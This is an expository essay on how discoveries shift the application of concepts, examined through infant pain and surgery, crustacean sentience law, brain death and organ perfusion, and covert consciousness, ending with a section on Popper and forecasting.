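Anand and Hickey brought the hormonal results together with evidence from anatomy and behaviour. They answered the argument about myelin by pointing out that even in adults, the fibres that carry nociceptive signals have little or no myelin. Slower conduction in newborns matters less because the signals travel a shorter distance. Nerve fibres from the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals, connect with the cortex between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation. In one trial, 90% of circumcised babies showed changes in behaviour for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of uncircumcised ones. In a similar trial, babies given a local anaesthetic did not show these changes.

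Anand and Hickey wrote that they could not determine from this evidence whether newborns experience pain as older children and adults do. They said that "nociceptive activity" was strictly the correct term, but used it interchangeably with "pain". They nevertheless concluded that humane considerations should apply as forcefully to newborns as to anyone else.

Others had raised the question of pain before the trial. Anand and Hickey's references include a 1968 article that asked whether circumcision requires an anaesthetic, a 1984 article on conceptual issues in the study of infant pain, and a 1985 *British Medical Journal* article, "Can a fetus feel pain?" According to National Geographic, nurses in intensive care units approached the Canadian researcher Celeste Johnston in the early 1980s, looking for a way to measure babies' pain. They seem to have assumed that the babies felt pain.

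Most of the dispute was about evidence, such as whether newborns' nerves and cortex were mature enough for pain, but the argument about memory was partly about what pain is. If an experience counts as pain only when the person can interpret it through earlier ones, a baby's first injury cannot be painful, however bad it feels. Without disputing the definition, Anand and Hickey pointed to signs that newborns do form memories, and added that even adults cannot remember pain itself, only the experiences that went with it.

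### Which finding changed the practice?

By 1981 Robinson and Gregory had reported evidence that fentanyl was safe for preterm babies having this operation. They gave "philosophic objections" as their reason for using the drug, which Anand and Hickey noted with some disapproval. Textbooks also recommended anaesthesia for newborns. Yet in 1987 Anand and Hickey still described minimal or no anaesthesia as widespread, so a safe drug and a moral reason for using it had not been enough to end the practice.

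The trial added evidence that withholding the drug could harm the baby in ways that doctors already cared about. Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain* explains that stress hormones broke down babies' stores of carbohydrate and fat, which could impair their recovery. In the same year, the American Academy of Pediatrics said that doctors could now safely give newborns anaesthesia and pain relief for surgery.

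Newspapers focused more on the pain. Anand recalled in his oral history that colleagues were lukewarm about his research, and that the press then denounced doctors for operating on babies without anaesthesia. The newspapers later printed apologies. The evidence about recovery may have persuaded doctors while the thought of babies in pain upset the public, but the two effects are hard to separate because both happened at about the same time.

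Official opinion changed faster than care did. A year after the trial, Tyler (1988) wrote in *Pain in the Neonate* that doctors had "virtually neglected" pain control in newborns. He called for better anaesthesia during surgery and better pain relief after surgery and for circumcision. Researchers were still collecting evidence about recovery five years after the first trial. In 1992 The Harvard Crimson reported that Anand and Hickey had reduced complications and deaths after infant heart surgery by giving high doses of sufentanil, another opioid.

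Circumcision would be a good test of which finding mattered more, because pain relief probably makes little difference to whether a healthy baby survives it. If doctors started using anaesthetics for major surgery but not for circumcision, the evidence about recovery probably persuaded them. If they changed both practices at the same time, they had probably come to believe that babies feel pain. Tyler found both kinds of care inadequate in 1988, so his review does not show which finding mattered more.

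Practice in intensive care wards offers some evidence that the belief that babies feel pain itself affects how doctors treat them. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates* reports that more than 40% of extremely preterm babies on ventilators receive fentanyl, although its benefits for them are uncertain. In the only multicentre randomised trial of continuous fentanyl for these babies, the drug lowered pain scores during brief procedures in the first three days but had no effect on prolonged pain from the ventilator. More of the babies who received it still needed a ventilator after a week. A review of 23 trials found that opioids probably make little or no difference to how long babies need ventilation or how many die. Doctors who give fentanyl to these babies therefore cannot be relying on clear evidence that it improves recovery.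 They treat the baby's pain as a reason in itself, though it is still unclear whether fentanyl is a good means of relieving it.

### How the 2021 review rated crabs and lobsters

Biologists asked whether crabs and lobsters feel pain long before anyone designed an experiment to find out. A 1984 review concluded that pain was highly unlikely in invertebrates, except possibly in cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives), according to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (Elwood, 2025). Another review, in 1986, concluded that some invertebrates had some kind of pain system.

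The first experiment to test for pain in decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters, crayfish and prawns, came in 2008. Barr and colleagues brushed acid or caustic soda on one antenna of glass prawns, which then groomed that antenna and rubbed it against the tank. The prawns did this less if they had first received benzocaine, a local anaesthetic. Unlike Anand in his early work, these researchers set out to study pain, but some of the relevant evidence came from researchers who did not. In 1988, a study of memory found that crabs hesitated to re-enter a compartment where they had received a single electric shock. Studies of anxiety in crayfish in 2014 and 2015 used electric shocks and never mentioned pain.

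By 2021 there was enough research for the British environment ministry to commission a review from Jonathan Birch and four colleagues. Birch and colleagues drew on more than 300 studies of cephalopods and decapods. They defined sentience as the capacity to have feelings, and concentrated on pain and other bad feelings. They used eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
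3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Its own nerve chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers, change its response to damage in a way that fits with pain.
5. It weighs the avoidance of damage or danger against the chance of a reward.
6. It protects an injured part flexibly, for instance by rubbing or guarding it.
7. It learns to associate damage with other events, or learns new ways to avoid it.
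8. When injured, it shows that it values painkillers or anaesthetics, for example by learning to take them.

The team recorded how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion. They counted a criterion only if their confidence was high or very high. Seven or eight criteria made the evidence of sentience "very strong", five or six made it "strong", three or four "substantial", and two "some" evidence. Applying this scheme to their ratings gives the following results, with octopuses for comparison:

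| Group | Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | Strong |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown |

Hardly anyone had studied penaeid shrimps, whereas many researchers had worked on crabs, so the shrimps' low scores do not show that they are less likely than crabs to feel pain. The team did not have high confidence that any group failed any criterion. The number of criteria a group is found to meet therefore depends on how much scientists have studied it as well as on what the animals are like.

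Birch and colleagues recommended that animal welfare law should cover all decapods and cephalopods, including the barely studied ones. They argued that lawmakers already protect every vertebrate on the basis of research on a few species, such as the laboratory rat. This appeal to consistency is reasonable, but it relies on shrimps being related to crabs, because the ratings alone would not justify protecting penaeid shrimps.

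The legal question was mostly factual. Under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, ministers could extend protection to an invertebrate if scientific evidence satisfied them that such animals could experience pain or suffering. Parliament had set this condition 15 years earlier, and the review had to find out which animals met it.

### Can an animal avoid damage without feeling it?

Several groups of scientists reject the evidence for pain in crustaceans. Elwood, who describes their objections in order to answer them, says many of these critics have links to the fishing industry. He also has a stake in the argument, since his laboratory ran many of the disputed experiments.

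Elwood's best reply to the objection that crustaceans respond to damage purely by reflex is an experiment with hermit crabs. These crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. He and a colleague wired shells and gave the crabs electric shocks that slowly grew stronger. The crabs first flinched at about the same voltage whichever kind of shell they were in, as one would expect of a reflex, but they abandoned a less preferred shell at a lower voltage than a preferred one. In later work, fewer crabs left their shells when the water smelled of a predator.

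*Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* (2024) describes a similar test with shore crabs, which normally hide from bright light. The crabs were more willing to enter a shelter where they had received shocks if the light outside was bright and the shocks were weak. The experimenters said the result was consistent with pain, but they could not prove what the crabs felt.

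These experiments rule out a simple reflex, but the crabs may still feel nothing. A crab's nervous system might compare a signal of damage with a signal about the quality of its shell without the crab feeling anything. People apparently form some simple associations unconsciously, so even learning does not guarantee feeling. Birch and colleagues accepted that an animal might conceivably meet any set of criteria without being sentient, but replied that certainty is too much to demand when the animals may be suffering severely.

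The sceptic's argument also applies to other species. Nobody can directly observe pain in a dog, or in a baby, as Anand and Hickey admitted. A sceptic who accepts that dogs and babies feel pain but denies that crabs do needs to name a relevant difference, and the obvious one is the brain. Humans and other mammals have a neocortex, the six-layered outer part of the brain most closely linked to conscious experience. Crabs have nothing like it, and their lineage has evolved separately from ours for more than 500 million years.

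Some critics conclude that crabs cannot feel pain because they lack the brain areas involved in human pain. Elwood answers that different structures can do the same job, since octopuses, crabs and people all see with very different brains. This weakens the claim that pain requires a cortex. But scientists can test whether an octopus sees by watching its behaviour, and they have no equally direct test of whether it feels pain. The dispute is partly about what pain is, because someone who identifies pain with a process in the mammalian brain will not count any crab behaviour as evidence of it.

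The critics also say the evidence comes from a few doubtful studies. In 2010 Puri and Faulkes brushed acid and caustic soda on the antennae of two kinds of shrimp and a crayfish, and reported no increase in grooming or rubbing. Elwood objects that they used 17 to 24 animals per analysis, compared with 144 in the 2008 experiment, and that their design could not test whether an anaesthetic reduced the response. He counts six studies in which decapods responded to irritating chemicals. These studies make it hard to deny that the animals detect the chemicals, but most cannot show what this feels like to the animals.

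Evidence from drugs is also hard to interpret. Benzocaine stops nerves from carrying signals, so it would reduce a prawn's antenna grooming even if prawns felt nothing. Morphine might be more informative because it can act on the brain. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) injected acid into crabs' legs. The crabs rubbed the injected leg, held it off the floor and sometimes cast it off. Morphine made them move about less but did not reduce any of these responses.

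Crustaceans may, as Elwood suggests, control pain without opioids. But he admits that if morphine had worked, researchers would have claimed the result as evidence that crustaceans feel pain. If so, morphine's failure should count at least slightly against that conclusion, unless they had a reason beforehand to expect it not to work.

More recent nerve recordings support part of the case that crabs feel pain. *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean* reports responses in the central nervous system, including the brain, when researchers applied pressure and acetic acid to shore crabs. The findings make it more likely that signals from these stimuli reach a part of the crab where pain could arise. The paper also says that nociceptors alone do not show that an animal feels pain.

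### What the law changed in kitchens

On 19 November 2021, the British government extended its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to all decapods and cephalopods, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). UFAW, an animal welfare charity, reproduced a government statement that the science was "now clear" that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain. The statement went further than the review, which by its own account could not put the question beyond reasonable doubt and had not covered molluscs other than cephalopods. The bill became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which legally recognises decapods and cephalopods as sentient, according to *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*.

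Lawmakers' acceptance that lobsters can suffer did not by itself make it illegal to boil them alive. Birch and colleagues had recommended banning live boiling wherever a more humane method was available, unless the cook effectively stunned the animal first. They had also found that electrical stunning reduces the nervous system's response to boiling water but does not eliminate it. Lawmakers still needed evidence about the best way to kill lobsters.

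Welsh regulations from 2014 prohibited anyone who killed an animal from causing it avoidable pain. Neve, in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*, reports that before the Act of 2022, campaigners had found it unclear whether this rule covered lobsters. In 2026 the Welsh government told them that it did not consider boiling animals alive an acceptable method of slaughter, and it joined in asking an expert committee for an opinion on the welfare of decapods. The wording of the regulations had not changed, but officials now took them to cover boiling lobsters alive.

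Since 2018, Switzerland has required cooks to stun lobsters before killing them because it presumes that crustaceans can feel pain, according to Western Standard's *New York City councillors move to ban restaurants from boiling crustaceans alive*. In December 2025, the British government promised guidance for England that live boiling is unacceptable.

Cooks may have been slower to change than surgeons partly because they gain less from changing. Fentanyl appeared to help babies recover, which surgeons wanted whether or not they believed babies felt pain. Stunning a lobster takes time and costs money, and a cook who doubts that lobsters feel pain has little other reason to do it. In November 2026, two New York councillors proposed fines of up to $100 for restaurants that repeatedly boil crustaceans alive. Plant Based News' *NYC Lawmakers Propose Ban On Boiling Lobsters Alive* reported that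 month that the practice was still routine in Britain, where the government had set no firm date for ending it.

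## How did life support change who counts as dead or conscious?

The mechanical ventilator created a new kind of patient, whereas newborn babies and crabs existed long before anyone studied their pain. Doctors adopted the ventilator to save people who could not breathe, and within twenty years they were unsure whether some of the people on it were alive.

### Failures that used to come together

The brain stem, at the base of the brain, drives breathing. The heart has its own pacemaker and keeps beating without the brain as long as it gets oxygen. When the brain stem fails, breathing stops, the blood runs out of oxygen, and the heart stops within minutes. When the heart fails first, the brain loses its blood supply and soon stops working. Before ventilators, a person who lost one of these functions soon lost the others, so doctors could judge death by whichever was easiest to check. According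 to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, doctors relied mainly on breathing and heartbeat, or on later signs such as rigor mortis.

In 1952 a polio epidemic in Copenhagen left many patients unable to breathe. Doctors had air pushed into their lungs through a tube in the windpipe, at first by medical students squeezing rubber bags. *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* reports that artificial ventilation halved deaths from polio, and that the Copenhagen hospital usually gets credit for the world's first intensive care unit. Iron lungs had kept some polio patients alive since the late 1920s, but the new method spread quickly, and hospitals began using it for other patients, including those with severe brain injuries.

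The ventilator was a new way to keep people alive, and people could value it for saving children with polio without rethinking death. But because a ventilator supplies oxygen, the heart can keep beating after the brain stem has stopped working. Doctors now had patients with a pulse and warm skin but no sign of brain function. People had learned the word "dead" from cases in which all these functions were gone, so past use of the word did not settle whether these patients were dead, just as past use of "cat" does not settle whether Waismann's gigantic animal is a cat.

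### From a deep coma to a criterion of death

In 1957, some anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII whether a deeply unconscious patient on a ventilator might already be dead. He replied that it was up to doctors to define death.

Two years later the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 such patients. According to *Brain death*, a clinical overview, the patients were comatose, did not breathe on their own, and had no brain-stem reflexes and no electrical activity on an electroencephalogram (EEG). Mollaret and Goulon called the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, but did not say that the patients were dead. *Death pluralism* reports that doctors used the term as a diagnosis for some years.

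Transplant surgery made the question more urgent. Surgeons get the best organs from a body whose blood is still circulating, but removing a living patient's heart would kill them. Under what is now called the dead donor rule, a donor must be dead before surgeons remove vital organs, and the removal must not cause the death. By 1965 surgeons had transplanted kidneys from a patient in *coma dépassé*, which *Brain death and postmortem organ donation* presents as a step towards the first accepted standard for brain death. Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in 1967.

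In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The patient had to be unresponsive, without reflexes, and unable to breathe off the ventilator. A flat EEG would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests after 24 hours and rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can produce a similar state.

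The committee gave two reasons for a new definition: patients with no hope of recovery were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and the old criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplantation. Neither reason is evidence that the patients were dead. The tests rested on the factual claim that nobody who met them would recover, but a patient can be beyond recovery and still alive. The committee was recommending that doctors use the word "dead" differently, which would change what they could do. Nickel and colleagues therefore count "dead" among the descriptive concepts that people have reinterpreted, and Hopster and colleagues would call this concepts mediating moral change.

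In 1980, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for American states to adopt, wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act with help from doctors, lawyers and a presidential commission on medical ethics. Under the act, whose text Bernat (2023) reproduces in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must follow accepted medical standards in deciding whether this has happened. Every state eventually adopted some form of the act.

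The drafters kept the old criterion so that doctors could still use it for the great majority of patients, who die without a ventilator. The neurologist James Bernat and his colleagues objected within months that the act should have had one criterion, the loss of all brain function, with two ways of testing for it. In their view, a stopped heart indicates death because the brain cannot survive without blood. The choice mattered little in practice at the time, since doctors would have declared the same people dead under either version.

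Other countries adopted different criteria. British doctors test only whether the brain stem has stopped working, which gives a different result from the American standard in rare cases where the injury spares the upper brain. Some philosophers wanted to count people as dead once they had permanently lost consciousness. The presidential commission rejected this proposal, which would have classified people in long-term vegetative states as dead, although they can breathe without help and every country regards them as alive.

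### Bodies that went on living

The biological rationale for the 1980 law was that an organism dies when its parts stop working together as a whole, and the brain was thought to keep them working together. On this account, a ventilator only concealed a death that had already happened, and the heart would stop soon whatever doctors did.

In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon published a review that undermined this expectation. He found about 175 reported cases in which a body had survived for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death. In the 56 cases with enough detail to analyse, younger patients tended to survive longer. One, who had fallen ill as a small child, had survived for more than 14 years. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) mentions another group that fits poorly with this expectation, pregnant women whose bodies continue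 to nourish a fetus after the diagnosis.

These numbers do not measure how often long survival is possible, because doctors usually withdraw support or remove organs soon after diagnosing brain death. Some of the older reports may also describe patients whose brains had not completely failed. But the rationale depended on the claim that no body could stay integrated without a brain, and a few well-diagnosed cases are enough to refute that. A body that digests food, heals wounds and grows over several years is doing much of what biologists mean by living.

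Unlike the ventilator, this evidence concerned a case that people already knew and could describe. Anyone who held to the accepted definition of death should have concluded that these patients were alive, which would make the evidence an application-changing discovery. Few doctors drew that conclusion. Bernat reports that clinicians at his lectures mostly accept brain death, while philosophers mostly criticise it.

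Defenders of brain death instead revised their reasons for it. Bernat defines death as the end of the organism as a whole, which he distinguishes from the sum of its parts, and argues that machines can sustain many of the parts after the whole has ceased to exist. His opponents accept this definition but deny that brain-dead patients meet it. In 2008 a presidential council conceded that the brain might not be the body's integrator, and proposed that an organism is alive as long as it actively deals with its surroundings, which includes the drive to breathe. Others regard brain death as a useful legal fiction.

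People replaced the argument easily, which suggests that it was not their main reason for calling these patients dead, though people can also keep a true belief after finding that their argument for it was bad. Doctors also used the concept of death to decide when they could stop treatment, and surgeons used it to decide when they could take organs. Neither use depended on how long a heart could keep beating.

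The case of Jahi McMath shows how hard it can be to tell whether the concept of death or the test for it has failed. In 2013 doctors in California declared the 13-year-old girl brain dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, the only state that exempts people with religious objections from a brain-based declaration of death. She was legally dead in California and alive in New Jersey, and her body survived until 2018. Shewmon, who studied videos of her, came to believe that she sometimes responded to commands. If he was right, the doctors' tests had missed some remaining brain function. Otherwise, hers was another case of a body surviving without a working brain, and better tests would not have settled whether she was alive.

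### A revision that stopped

Some patients meet the medical standard for death but not the literal wording of the law, which requires that "all functions" of the brain have stopped. The hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, releases a hormone that keeps the kidneys from losing too much water. Bernat reports recent studies in which up to half of the patients found brain-dead by the standard tests still produced enough of this hormone. The hypothalamus partly depends on blood vessels outside the skull, which can stay open when swelling cuts off blood to the rest of the brain.

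One could conclude that doctors had been declaring living people dead, or that the law had been too strict about what death requires. The American Academy of Neurology took the second view and called the remaining function inconsequential. The Uniform Law Commission's committees, which began revising the act in 2021, also agreed that when the law differs from accepted medical practice, the law should generally change.

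The committee considered requiring only that the brain stop functioning as a whole, so that minor functions such as hormone release could continue. It also considered keeping the existing wording but tightening the tests, for instance by requiring scans showing that no blood was reaching the brain. Bernat expected neurologists to resist tighter tests because they regard brain death as a bedside diagnosis, and transplant organisations to oppose them because they would reduce the number of donors. A third option was to let families refuse a brain-based declaration of death.

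The commission suspended the work on 22 September 2023. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, attributes the failure to evidence that bodies can survive for years after the diagnosis. The commissioners had learned that the old rationale was mistaken but could not agree on what should follow.

In its 2023 guideline, the American Academy of Neurology replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" and repeated that doctors may declare brain death in a patient who still produces hormones. Fitzsimmons and colleagues argue that this conflicts with state law. They want to keep the legal standard and improve the testing, partly because doctors sometimes skip or misread required steps. The academy had long said that no correctly diagnosed patient had recovered brain function, but in 2023 it acknowledged two false positives. Nevada has avoided the conflict by writing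 the academy's guidelines into its law.

The academy also maintains that death is a biological reality which doctors can determine objectively. That would be easier to accept if doctors had discovered that hormone release was irrelevant to death, but they found only that it sometimes continues and then judged that it does not matter. The judgment is sensible for identifying people who can never again breathe or be conscious, but it is harder to defend as an application of the 1980 wording.

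### Restarting the blood after a declaration of death

A newer heart transplant method has raised doubts about the older, circulatory criterion for death. When a patient has severe brain damage but is not brain dead, the family may agree to withdraw life support and donate the patient's organs. According to Medscape's *Does New Heart Transplant Method Challenge Definition of Death?*, doctors normally wait five minutes after the heart stops, declare death, and then let surgeons begin removing the organs. By then the organs have been without oxygen, which damages the heart in particular.

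Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) is a way to limit this damage. Surgeons close the blood vessels that lead to the donor's head and then attach a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through the other organs while they are still in the body. The abdominal form supplies organs such as the liver and kidneys. The thoraco-abdominal form also supplies the heart and lungs, and the heart may start beating again. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, and supporters expect NRP to provide more organs in better condition. Its use in the United States has grown considerably since 2020.

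The dispute is about the difference between "irreversible" and "permanent". Bernat explains that a function has ceased irreversibly if available technology cannot restore it, and permanently if it will not restart by itself and nobody is going to restart it. Alexander Capron, who directed the staff of the presidential commission, told Bernat that the commission had used the words interchangeably when it endorsed the 1980 law. When he later learned of the distinction, he said that the commission had meant "permanent".

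Doctors can often restart a heart five minutes after it stops, so a loss of circulation may be permanent, because nobody will try to reverse it, without being irreversible. If permanent loss counts as death, then death depends partly on other people's plans: two patients could be in exactly the same physical condition, and only the one nobody intended to resuscitate would be dead. This mattered little as long as donors' circulation stayed stopped, because permanent loss soon became irreversible.

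In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), doctors declare that a patient's circulation has been lost, then deliberately restart it. The American College of Physicians objected in 2021 that the loss could not have been irreversible if the team then reversed it, as Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024) reports. Replacing "irreversible" with "permanent" does not help much, because the plan is to restore blood flow.

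The ethics committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, raised a slightly different objection from the physicians' in *Ethical Analysis of Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2024). The committee accepted that doctors correctly declare the donor dead, but asked whether the donor still meets the circulatory criterion once blood is flowing again. Nobody has tested the donor for brain death at that point, so the donor might not demonstrably meet either legal criterion when surgeons remove the organs. The committee concluded that it was unclear whether NRP complies with the dead donor rule.

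Supporters answer by questioning what "circulation" means. CBHD's *Reviving Organs, Redefining Death* reports that the American Society of Transplant Surgeons prefers the term "in situ tissue perfusion", reasoning that surgeons are preserving organs rather than resuscitating anybody. The argument for the new term is that a kidney kept alive by a pump in a box does not bring its donor back to life, and it is not obvious why keeping the same kidney alive inside the body should do so. If the brain is what matters, as Bernat and his colleagues argued in 1981, circulation counts only when it reaches the brain.

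Surgeons use clamps to keep the restored blood flow from reaching the donor's brain. The College of Physicians described the procedure as involving the "induction of brain death". If the brain could have regained some function with restored blood flow, the clamps prevent this. Supporters can say that the clamps leave the brain as it was when doctors declared death, while critics can say that surgeons are completing a death they were supposed to wait for. Both descriptions fit the operation, and the choice between them affects whether it breaks the dead donor rule.

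### The guidelines of November 2026

Part of the dispute is factual, because clamps can fail. In a November 2025 safety notice, *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols*, OPTN said it had verified reports of blood unexpectedly reaching donors' brains. It called such events extremely rare and listed unusual anatomy, undetected side vessels and faulty clamping as possible causes. In a public comment on OPTN's website, the transplant surgeon Claire Morgan described a New Jersey case in which a donor's brain had received blood for nearly an hour.

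The notice advised surgeons to cut the vessels to the head as well as clamp them, so that any blood that got past the clamps would drain out of the body. In May 2026 OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* added that teams must not give donors paralysing drugs, which could hide movement or an attempt to breathe. Muscle relaxants had hidden signs of pain in newborns in the same way, by preventing movement. If a donor showed signs of life, the team should immediately return the donor to the doctors who had been caring for them.

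On 6 November 2026 the network's board approved the first phase of national guidelines for NRP, to take effect on 6 December. According to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the guidelines call for surgeons to clamp and cut the vessels and recommend against paralysing drugs. The board adopted this phase as an emergency measure before the public could comment, although OPTN had earlier promised that any NRP policy would go through public comment first.

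Morgan doubts that the guidelines add much protection, because most surgeons already clamp and cut the vessels. Better techniques and monitoring could resolve her concern about blood reaching the brain. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, raised a different objection, telling NPR that donors are no longer dead once their circulation restarts. That objection would stand even if no blood reached the brain. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the federal agency overseeing the system, replied that NRP is safe if surgeons do it properly, which addresses Morgan's concern but hardly addresses Ross's.

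Under these safeguards, the network nevertheless treats the brain as decisive in practice, although the criterion used to declare the donor dead mentions only circulation and breathing. Under the May recommendations, the donor's heart is expected to beat during thoraco-abdominal NRP, but an attempt to breathe is a reason to stop.

### People who could hear the question

Intensive care also saved people with severe brain injuries who were plainly not dead. Some of them came out of a coma into a condition that doctors named the vegetative state in 1972. Patients in this state open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Doctors tested for awareness by asking patients to do something, such as squeeze a hand, so a patient who understood but could not move would fail the test.

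In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been unresponsive for five months after a traffic accident. They scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as parts of the brain become active, and asked her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. The tennis instruction produced activity in an area involved in planning movement, and the house instruction produced activity in areas involved in navigation. Her results looked like those of healthy volunteers.

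Some critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically. Owen and his colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds of each task, until they told the patient to rest, and that an automatic reaction to a word should fade much sooner. Deliberate imagining is therefore the more likely explanation, though one patient could not show how common such cases were.

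In a much larger study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues used fMRI, EEG or both to assess 353 people with disorders of consciousness at six centres. They asked them, for example, to imagine opening and closing a hand, and then to stop. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) showed brain activity that followed the instructions.

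The researchers also tested 112 patients who could respond visibly, and only 43 (38%) showed the expected brain activity. The method therefore misses many people who can follow instructions, so more than a quarter of the unresponsive group may have been aware. But specialist centres had selected the patients, so the study does not show how many people in ordinary nursing homes are in this condition.

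These findings changed which patients people regarded as conscious without changing what "conscious" means. Almost everyone already accepted that someone who understands a request and carries it out for half a minute is conscious, but doctors had lacked a way to detect these patients doing so. A sceptic might suppose that a brain could follow such instructions without anyone being aware of them. That sceptic would be doubting the evidence, but would still be using "aware" in the ordinary sense.

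The researchers needed a new diagnosis, "cognitive motor dissociation", because "vegetative" had implied that a patient was unaware. In 2020 the European Academy of Neurology recommended that doctors combine bedside examination, EEG and brain imaging, and classify patients by the highest level of consciousness that any of the three reveals. Unlike the Harvard committee's rule, which concerned what to call patients once doctors had examined them, this one concerns how to look for consciousness.

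A perfect test for awareness would show whether an unresponsive patient was conscious, but it wouldn't settle whether a brain-dead body that grows and heals is a dead person, since both sides already agree that nobody in it is conscious. Covert awareness has still affected the argument about death. Bernat reports that members of the law commission's committees worried about how hard it is to detect, and he thought this made them very unlikely to adopt a definition based on consciousness alone. Even people who believe that a person dies when consciousness ends for good may not want a law that relies on doctors to recognise when that has happened.

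### How soon people saw the question

| Technique | In use | Question recognised | Rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation in intensive care | 1952 | 1957, by anaesthetists; 1959, first description of patients | 1968 Harvard criteria; 1980 model law |
| NRP | By 2015, in British heart transplants; growing American use from 2020 | 2021, by the College of Physicians | First national American guidelines, 2026 |
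| Functional brain imaging | Early 1990s | 2006, as a question of fact | 2020 European guideline |

The people who treated patients were the first to notice each problem. Anaesthetists, for example, needed to know whether they could switch off a ventilator. By the time surgeons began to use NRP widely, doctors and philosophers had been arguing about the definition of death for half a century, so they knew which words to check. The doctors in Copenhagen in 1952 had an epidemic to deal with and no earlier dispute to warn them that a breathing machine might make death harder to define. Because of this difference, the dates do not show that later generations became quicker at recognising conceptual questions.

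## How well can people tell the two kinds apart in advance?

Someone predicting in 1950 whether research on artificial breathing would change who counts as dead would have had to forecast three things. The first was whether anyone would build a machine that could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working. The second was which concept the machine would affect, which might have been "treatment" or "suffering" instead of "death". The third was how people would apply the concept once they had to. They might call the new patients dead, call them alive, or make up a new word for them.

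A person can be good at one of these forecasts and bad at another. Suppose that in 2005 a biologist thinks there is a 0.5 chance that experiments will show crabs weighing injury against other needs. If they do, she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the result will bear on whether crabs feel pain, and if it does, a 0.3 chance that Parliament will respond by protecting crabs. (The numbers are invented.) Her probability for the whole sequence is:

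0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12

She was right that the experiments would matter to the concept of pain, but she would have bet against the law that Britain passed in 2022. Her mistake was about politicians, and anyone who scored only her final bet might wrongly conclude that she could not recognise an application-changing discovery.

To tell the two kinds of discovery apart in advance, people mainly need to predict which concept a finding would affect. But they can only do this for findings they have already thought of.

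### What Popper's argument rules out

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and scientific methods cannot predict what people will come to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought future knowledge was unpredictable because no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Anyone who could state today a theory that physicists will discover in ten years would already have that theory.

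This argument rules out only some forecasts of the finding. Before Barr and Elwood gave morphine to shore crabs, they could have listed the main possible results and put a probability on each, though they could not have included a result that nobody had imagined.

Popper also distinguished conditional predictions ("If X takes place, then Y will take place") from prophecies that Y will happen whatever else happens. He thought that most predictions in natural science are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and human societies are neither.

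People can forecast both the concept and the verdict conditionally. Doctors in 1950 could have asked whether a patient would be dead if a machine kept the heart beating without the brain, even without knowing whether anyone would build the machine. Some of the ideas they needed were already available. Nickel and colleagues report that the neurologist Robert Schwab, who later sat on the Harvard committee, measured an emergency patient's brain activity in 1941 and concluded that electrical recordings showed the time of death more exactly than the heartbeat did.

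One can forecast the concept mostly by working out what a finding would imply, given the conditions under which people use a word. Forecasting the verdict requires predicting what a society will do, and Popper's doubts about such predictions apply in full. In 1966, two years before the Harvard criteria, doctors and others at a London symposium on death and transplantation could not agree on whether to redefine death, or on what the signs of it should be if they did. They were debating what people ought to say rather than predicting it, but their disagreement would have given a forecaster little evidence for a prediction.

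Popper's argument also limits forecasts of the verdict when people respond to a new case by inventing a concept. Another neurologist, C. Miller Fisher, said of the comatose patients he saw in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". Fisher could not have predicted in detail the concept that doctors later used for such patients without inventing it himself.

### Early ignorance and late entrenchment

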